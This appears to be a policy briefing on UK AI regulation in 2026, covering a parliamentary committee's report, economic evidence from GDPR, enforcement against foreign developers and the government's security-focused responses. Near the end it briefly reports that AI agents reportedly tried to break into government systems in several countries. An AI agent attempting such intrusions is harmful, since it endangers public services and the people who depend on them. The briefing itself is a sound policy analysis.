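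Drayson runs a much smaller company, Locai, which adapts open-source models and offers a competitor to ChatGPT. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulation was "an enabler of trust" and that the UK's current framework was inadequate. He wanted an independent body with access to all the training data of foundation models. Like Sherman, though, he preferred separate rules for each sector, because the risks of a customer service tool differ from those of a medical one.

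Locai does not let under-18s use its product and delays features it considers risky, according to Tech.eu's *No AI can promise to be safe* (2026). Drayson told members that no regulation required the age limit. A law could make less careful rivals bear similar costs, which would help a company like his. He also has a commercial interest in strict rules on training data, since Locai advertises that it does not train on its users' data. His support shows that small developers can favour regulation, but one founder's view does not show that most do.

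### What happened after GDPR

Economists have studied the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in detail. It took effect in May 2018, while the UK was still in the EU, and the UK GDPR is based on it.

In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. Using American companies as a comparison helps rule out worldwide changes in investment as the cause. But the data covers only about four months under GDPR, so some investors may have been waiting to see how it worked.

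In a 2022 study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that the law reduced the benefit people got from apps by about a third in the long run. Because the law affected the whole store at once, its effect is harder to separate from other changes at the time. Some of the apps that left may have been misusing people's data, in which case their departure was part of the law's purpose.

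Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. One week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

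These percentages are not direct estimates of the AI Bill's effects. GDPR affects almost every business that holds customer data, while the Committee's heaviest duties would apply only to high-risk systems. The effect on the whole technology sector could therefore be smaller. It could be larger for a firm with a high-risk system, because GDPR does not generally require a regulator's permission before a launch.

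The finding about suppliers is the most relevant to the Bill. A supermarket that had to carry out due diligence on its recruitment software might choose Microsoft over a ten-person firm because Microsoft could provide more paperwork. Product certification would help the small firm compete.

### Early evidence on the EU AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so most of the available evidence is about what companies expected. In 2022 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, and its partners surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU. Half thought the Act would slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving outside the EU.

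The survey took place before the EU had agreed the final text, and saying a company might move is much easier than moving it. But a third of the start-ups thought their systems would count as high-risk, compared with the 5% to 15% the European Commission had expected. Either the Commission had underestimated the law's reach or many founders were unnecessarily worried. Either way, unclear categories could put off investors before any duties began, and the Committee's Bill could have the same effect.

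### Would a law make people trust AI?

In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 people in the UK. They found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% in their previous survey, and that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm to the public.

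This is good evidence that people want regulation, and in particular that they want regulators to have the power to stop a product, which the Committee says they lack. It is weaker evidence that regulation would increase the use of AI. People who say they would be more comfortable may not change what they do, and many already use chatbots without a specific AI law. Respondents to the comfort question also did not have to weigh safer products against higher prices or later launches. A stronger test would compare how many people used the same product with and without a regulator's approval.

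Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK will benefit from AI only if people adopt it with trust. He and the Committee disagree about whether existing law is enough to earn that trust.

### How UK law can reach a foreign developer

Some UK laws already apply to companies with no office in the country. The UK GDPR covers a foreign business that offers goods or services to people in the UK. The Online Safety Act covers a foreign platform if, for example, it has a significant number of UK users or the UK is one of its target markets. An AI Bill could use similar tests. An American company selling chatbot subscriptions to British customers would then have to obey the law, wherever it had trained the model.

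The Bill could also work through British customers. If a supermarket could not legally use unapproved recruitment software, an American supplier that wanted its business would have to provide the evidence needed for approval. A regulator could enforce this rule entirely within the UK. But the rule would make the supermarket responsible for getting information from a more powerful company, which is part of what the Committee objects to now.

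A national rule is easier to apply to a finished product than to the model inside it. Sherman told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Meta does not build separate models for the UK, France and the United States. Meta could add a warning to the British version of an app fairly cheaply, but if UK law required different training data, it would have to change its model worldwide or stop offering it in Britain.

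UK rules sometimes change products elsewhere. Sherman said the UK's code on designing online services for children had strongly influenced how Meta thinks about protecting young users. The UK GDPR and some other laws also required Meta to give people tools to see the data it holds about them, and Meta offered those tools worldwide. But it doesn't apply the EU's formal disclosure requirements to British users, so a company may choose which national rules to extend to other countries.

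In October 2026 the government also sought powers over foreign developers by proposing a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Because British inspectors could not force their way into a laboratory in San Francisco, the power would depend largely on the company's wish to keep doing business in the UK.

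### Which sanctions would work?

The Committee wants "strong sanctions". A fine based on worldwide turnover would matter even to a very large company. UK courts could enforce it against the company's UK assets, but American courts do not generally enforce penalties imposed by foreign governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London, so they are easier to pursue than a company with no staff or property in the UK.

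Ofcom has already had difficulty enforcing the Online Safety Act against a foreign company. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information under the Act. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Clearview AI has been disputing its fine of more than £7.5 million since 2022.

Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop working with a website, or internet providers to block it. The same power would work fairly well against a chatbot that depends on British subscribers, but it would do little to stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. The government could also refuse to buy from a company that broke the law, which might worry a supplier to the NHS more than a modest fine would.

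### Would companies keep their products out of Britain?

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He noted that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, and said that losing access to them "would be counterproductive" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He was answering calls for a law to slow down the most advanced AI, so his warning applies more directly to Alex Sobel's bill on superintelligence than to the Committee's proposed duties for recruitment software.

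Companies sometimes withhold products. In 2024 Apple delayed a set of AI features in the EU, citing competition law, and introduced them there in April 2025. Meta said in July 2024 that the EU's regulatory environment was too unpredictable for it to release a model there that handled images as well as text. In the UK, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option for cloud storage in February 2025 after the government demanded access to users' data. The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British visitors in September 2025 after the data protection regulator warned its owner of a possible fine.

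None of these decisions was a response to the kind of law the Committee proposes, and the large companies kept selling most of their products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed in 2025 to follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Meta refused, but stayed in the European market. A leading developer therefore seems more likely to delay a product or withhold a feature than to withdraw completely. A small foreign firm with few British customers would have more reason to leave permanently.

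The UK has less bargaining power than the EU, which has more than six times as many people. Even a delay of a few months in getting new models could be harmful if British companies had to defend their computers with older models than their attackers were using. The risk would be highest for rules that required a developer to change a model or postpone its release worldwide.

Parliament could reduce the risk by accepting evidence companies had already prepared for the EU. An American company that had documented its recruitment software for European customers would then have little extra work, and a British firm that exported to the EU could use one set of tests for both markets. Prior approval would still add a delay that the EU's self-certification mostly avoids, but the regulator could limit it by setting a firm deadline for decisions.

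Narayan described a slower way to gain bargaining power. According to Computer Weekly, he told the Committee that the UK should secure essential supplies such as chips, buy from a wider range of companies and eventually build more of its own technology. If British hospitals and businesses could easily switch suppliers, one developer's threat to leave would matter much less.

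## How has the government responded?

The government's formal reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November 2026, but none had appeared by early December. Ministers have made many announcements about AI in the meantime, mostly about cyber attacks and the danger of losing control of the most advanced models. Very little of what they announced would help someone who lost a job or a benefit because of biased software.

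### The missed deadline

The two-month deadline is a convention set out in Cabinet Office guidance. No law requires departments to meet it, so nobody can take ministers to court for being late. The government normally replies by accepting or rejecting each recommendation, with reasons. Until the reply arrives, the Committee cannot know, for example, whether ministers object to a single regulator on principle or only because of its cost.

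Governments often reply late, so a delay of three weeks is weak evidence that ministers dislike the proposals. The change of Prime Minister may also have slowed the reply. Andy Burnham's government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI during the inquiry. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that by 22 July peers were pressing ministers to explain their funding and strategy for AI and science. Kanishka Narayan's October speech came from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Home Office handles police cameras, and a fourth department handles data protection. All four departments would probably need to agree on a reply to all 20 recommendations.

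In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, ten people from campaign groups and a Cambridge research centre complained to Burnham that the government had not replied. Three of them, tèmítópé lasade-anderson, Silkie Carlo and Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion, had given evidence to the Committee. The ten feared that the missing reply reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks the human rights implications" of AI. The missed deadline cannot show that by itself, and ministers' announcements are better evidence.

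The signatories asked for an AI Bill much like the Committee's, with duties across the AI lifecycle, bans, an independent regulator and ratification of the Framework Convention. They also asked for no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights. That last request could be hard to reconcile with the Convention, which excludes national defence.

The Committee can write to Narayan to ask when the government will reply, and publish the letter. It can invite him back to explain the delay, although a select committee cannot order an MP or a peer to attend. Its members sit in both Houses, so they can also question ministers and seek debates in each.

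The committee's best opportunity may be its routine scrutiny of government bills, to which its members can propose amendments. When the government introduces the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules on facial recognition, members could try to add safeguards from their report without waiting for an AI Bill.

### A law promised since 2024

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech that July, but left AI out of the list of bills they published with it.

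In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said there would be an AI law within a year. It would have turned developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and made AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, more independent of ministers. By June 2025 Kyle wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright, and had delayed it until the next session of Parliament. Keir Starmer's government never introduced either version, and no AI bill followed the King's Speech of 2026.

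Ministers have since hinted at narrower powers. In August they left open the possibility of requiring tests before release for the most advanced models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A month later they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

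Narayan was much less encouraging at Labour's conference in the autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan also claimed that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

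The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. A developer that copies other people's work without permission is more likely to be sued by the owners than prosecuted. UK copyright law also largely does not cover training abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training after accepting there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

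In any case, copyright law would be no substitute for the Committee's proposals. The recruitment firm in the earlier example could pay for every CV in its training data and still sell software that gives women lower scores.

Each version of the promised law dealt mainly with the companies that build the most powerful models. Even if ministers had kept their 2024 promise in full, most employers, councils and recruitment firms would have had no new duties. The Committee is asking for far more than the delayed bill would have done, so ministers could revive Kyle's plan without accepting most of the Committee's recommendations.

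### Narayan's October plans

Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, four weeks after the Committee published its report. In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as new laws.

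The comparison supports the Committee's case at least as much as his. An Act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors the power to enter mills and penalise owners. AISI has over 100 technical experts, many more than the first inspectorate, but it has no power to enter a laboratory or fine anyone.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement made the same day, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He said ministers had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. This access is good for the quality of AISI's research. But the effort to retain it supports the Committee's criticism of voluntary testing, because a regulator with a legal right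 to test a model would not have to negotiate for access.

Narayan made several other announcements:

- Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments, and ministers would extend the programme.
- Officials were planning how to respond when an AI agent causes serious harm, which would include finding out what went wrong and supporting the people affected.
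- The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help to check developers' claims about their systems.
- An AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, would report directly to the Prime Minister.

He began the statement with two present harms, deepfake fraud and the "nudification" apps that people use to humiliate and blackmail victims. But he did not mention discrimination, privacy, or any new way for people to seek a legal remedy. The plan to support people affected by AI agents comes closest, but it is for major incidents, and an unfair score for a job applicant is unlikely to count as one.

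### The new clause in the cyber security bill

Only one government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, has changed much in response to AI since the report. Narayan said on 12 October that ministers were considering whether the bill could cover AI better, for instance by having organisations report near misses. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later.

Accounts of the amendment differ in emphasis. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry. Smith, who opposes the clause, emphasises ministers' wide discretion to inspect and test, backed by sanctions for companies that refuse. Both accounts could be right, since a clause can have a modest purpose and still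 be broad enough for a later minister to use more aggressively.

The bill would reach AI developers through their customers. Smith explains that if an electricity company uses an AI model to control part of its network, the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier, even if the developer is based abroad. A supermarket that uses software to screen CVs does not provide an essential service of this kind, so the software's supplier would probably stay outside the bill. If a hospital used the same software, the bill would address the risk of attackers using it to disrupt the hospital, but would not treat a biased shortlist as a security incident.

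Other parts of the bill resemble the Committee's ideas about openness. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72. Data centres and some digital and IT companies would then have to identify and notify the customers it had probably harmed. The Committee wants people to receive similar notice when AI significantly affects them, including when it works as intended.

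Telecompaper reports that the government also proposed to limit the countries it could share information with under the bill to members of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

Smith objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left about a week before the main debate on it. The Committee would consult the public before settling its list of banned uses, whereas the government is asking Parliament for this power first and will consult on how to use it afterwards.

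The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Both Houses must agree on the text before the bill can receive royal assent.

### Four guardrails and a "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November Burnham answered questions from the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control. He also wrote to the committee about AI that day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

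The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
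- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI will publish proposals for international standards, which Burnham hopes to include in a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked developers to be transparent and to accept independent evaluation, but did not announce a law requiring this.

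The Prime Minister's Office also linked the statement to a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham believed AI tools had probably made the attack possible, and he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. The cyber security bill does not currently cover government services, so ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

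The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is about 29 times the Equality and Human Rights Commission's frozen annual budget. The comparison gives some idea of the government's priorities, but it is rough because the £500 million has several purposes and may have to last more than a year.

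### How the steps compare with the Committee's demands

The table compares these steps with the Committee's main demands. "Partly met" includes firm government proposals that Parliament has not yet passed. The government has not formally replied to the Committee, so the judgements are based on what ministers have said and done elsewhere.

| The Committee's demand | Result by early December 2026 | What the government has done |
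|---|---|---|
| An AI Bill covering all kinds of AI | Unanswered | Narayan resists "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", but he was talking about superintelligence |
| Bans on uses incompatible with human rights | Partly met | Has acted against AI-made intimate images and promised limits on police facial recognition; nothing on subliminal techniques or emotional inference |
| Ban on very powerful and dangerous AI | Refused in effect | Rejected Alex Sobel's bill on superintelligence |
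| Approval before release for high-risk systems | Unanswered | Relies on voluntary tests, and only of the most advanced models |
| Due diligence by developers and deployers | Unanswered | Some suppliers to essential services may get security duties |
| Telling people when AI affects them | Unanswered | Wants developers to publish risks and report incidents |
| Stronger rules on automated decisions | Unanswered | No change to the looser rules that began in February 2026 |
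| A single independent regulator | Unanswered | Created a taskforce and a Cabinet committee, neither of them independent |
| Legal powers over AI models | Partly met | The cyber security bill may allow inspections and tests for security reasons |
| Better remedies for people harmed by AI | Unanswered | No new right to complain or claim compensation |
| Full effect for the Framework Convention | Unanswered | Signed in 2024 but not ratified |

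The government has not fully met any of these demands. It would be unfair to expect a new law within three months of a report, but ministers could realistically have committed to consulting on one. They made several other announcements about AI in that time.

The government's action on the two partly met demands also owes little to the Committee. The Home Office had begun consulting on police biometrics in 2025, and ministers changed the cyber security bill because of fears about hacking. The table therefore shows where the government's plans overlap with the Committee's demands, not how much the Committee influenced the government.

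### Discrimination, privacy and remedy

Burnham's guardrails could cover some of the Committee's concerns, but only if each were interpreted more broadly than he has defined it. The first is that AI should do what people want, but it doesn't specify which people. The recruitment firm's software did what the firm wanted when it deducted points for career gaps, as the firm had told it to, but this was unfair to the shop manager.

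The reporting guardrail could help her if governments counted discrimination as an incident. The recruitment firm would then have to disclose that people with career breaks scored 15 points lower. Independent checks could also help if the experts tested for bias. But the standards will come from AISI, whose expertise is in security, so somebody with expertise in equality law, probably at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, would have to be involved.

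Privacy gains more directly from the government's work, because better cyber defences make it harder for criminals to steal medical or benefits records. But these defences don't stop an organisation that lawfully holds the data from using it to infer that an employee is pregnant. The Committee heard mostly about this second kind of problem.

The new measures do least to improve remedies, since none gives individuals another way to complain, obtain evidence or claim compensation. A company that breached the cyber security rules would be accountable to a regulator, but the shop manager would find it no easier to bring a claim against the supermarket.

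Sexualised deepfakes are the main exception. In his speech, Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also mentioned standing up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk, whose AI model Grok had generated such images. Ministers acted quickly on a harm that was visible and widely condemned, but other harms, such as a prisoner spending an extra year in a high-security jail because of a faulty score, attract much less attention.

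Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that is already happening. The government has understandable reasons to start with security. AI agents had reportedly tried to break into government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada, and the DWP, which pays benefits to millions of people, had just been attacked. An attack that stopped those payments would itself be a serious human rights problem.

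But the two kinds of work need not compete much. Ministers could raise the equality commission's budget or require employers to tell applicants about AI without taking AISI's engineers off frontier model testing. The Open Rights Group letter also points out that some of the harm comes from the state itself. It cites automated systems that it says have led to Black people being denied housing and welfare, and AI tools used in asylum decisions. Ministers could change how their own departments use such tools without a new Act or anyone else's agreement.

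### Why ministers put international agreement first

Narayan argued that Britain cannot be "an isolated island" because developers now distribute very capable models openly. If a Chinese company publishes a model that helps people hack hospitals, a British law on releasing models will not stop a criminal in Leeds from downloading it, or one abroad from using it against a hospital in Leeds. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, so a G20 agreement could achieve something that a British law cannot.

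Ministers also worry about losing access to new models, a risk Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds raised on 6 December. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure gives ministers some reason for caution. But the gap is four percentage points, and the figures do not separate the effect of AI law from that of privacy or competition law.

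A G20 agreement would take time and might achieve little, because the group works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that Burnham will keep to his timetable. Britain's own record is mixed. In February 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which dozens of other countries accepted.

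The argument for waiting is much weaker for most of the Committee's proposals. When a Birmingham supermarket uses software to reject a local woman, Parliament can regulate the supermarket whatever China or the United States does. The same is true of a prison that uses risk scores or a council that looks for benefit fraud. Only the duties on foreign model developers depend heavily on cooperation from abroad. Even for those duties, the government's own clause in the cyber security bill assumes that British law can influence a foreign company through its British customers.

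There is also already an international agreement on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention. The government could begin to ratify it by laying the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days. UK governments normally bring domestic law into line with a treaty before ratifying it. If Narayan is right that existing law largely deals with harm from AI, little of that law should need to change. If officials have found gaps that prevent ratification, ministers could publish them, which would also answer the question Dame Chi Onwurah put to Narayan in February.
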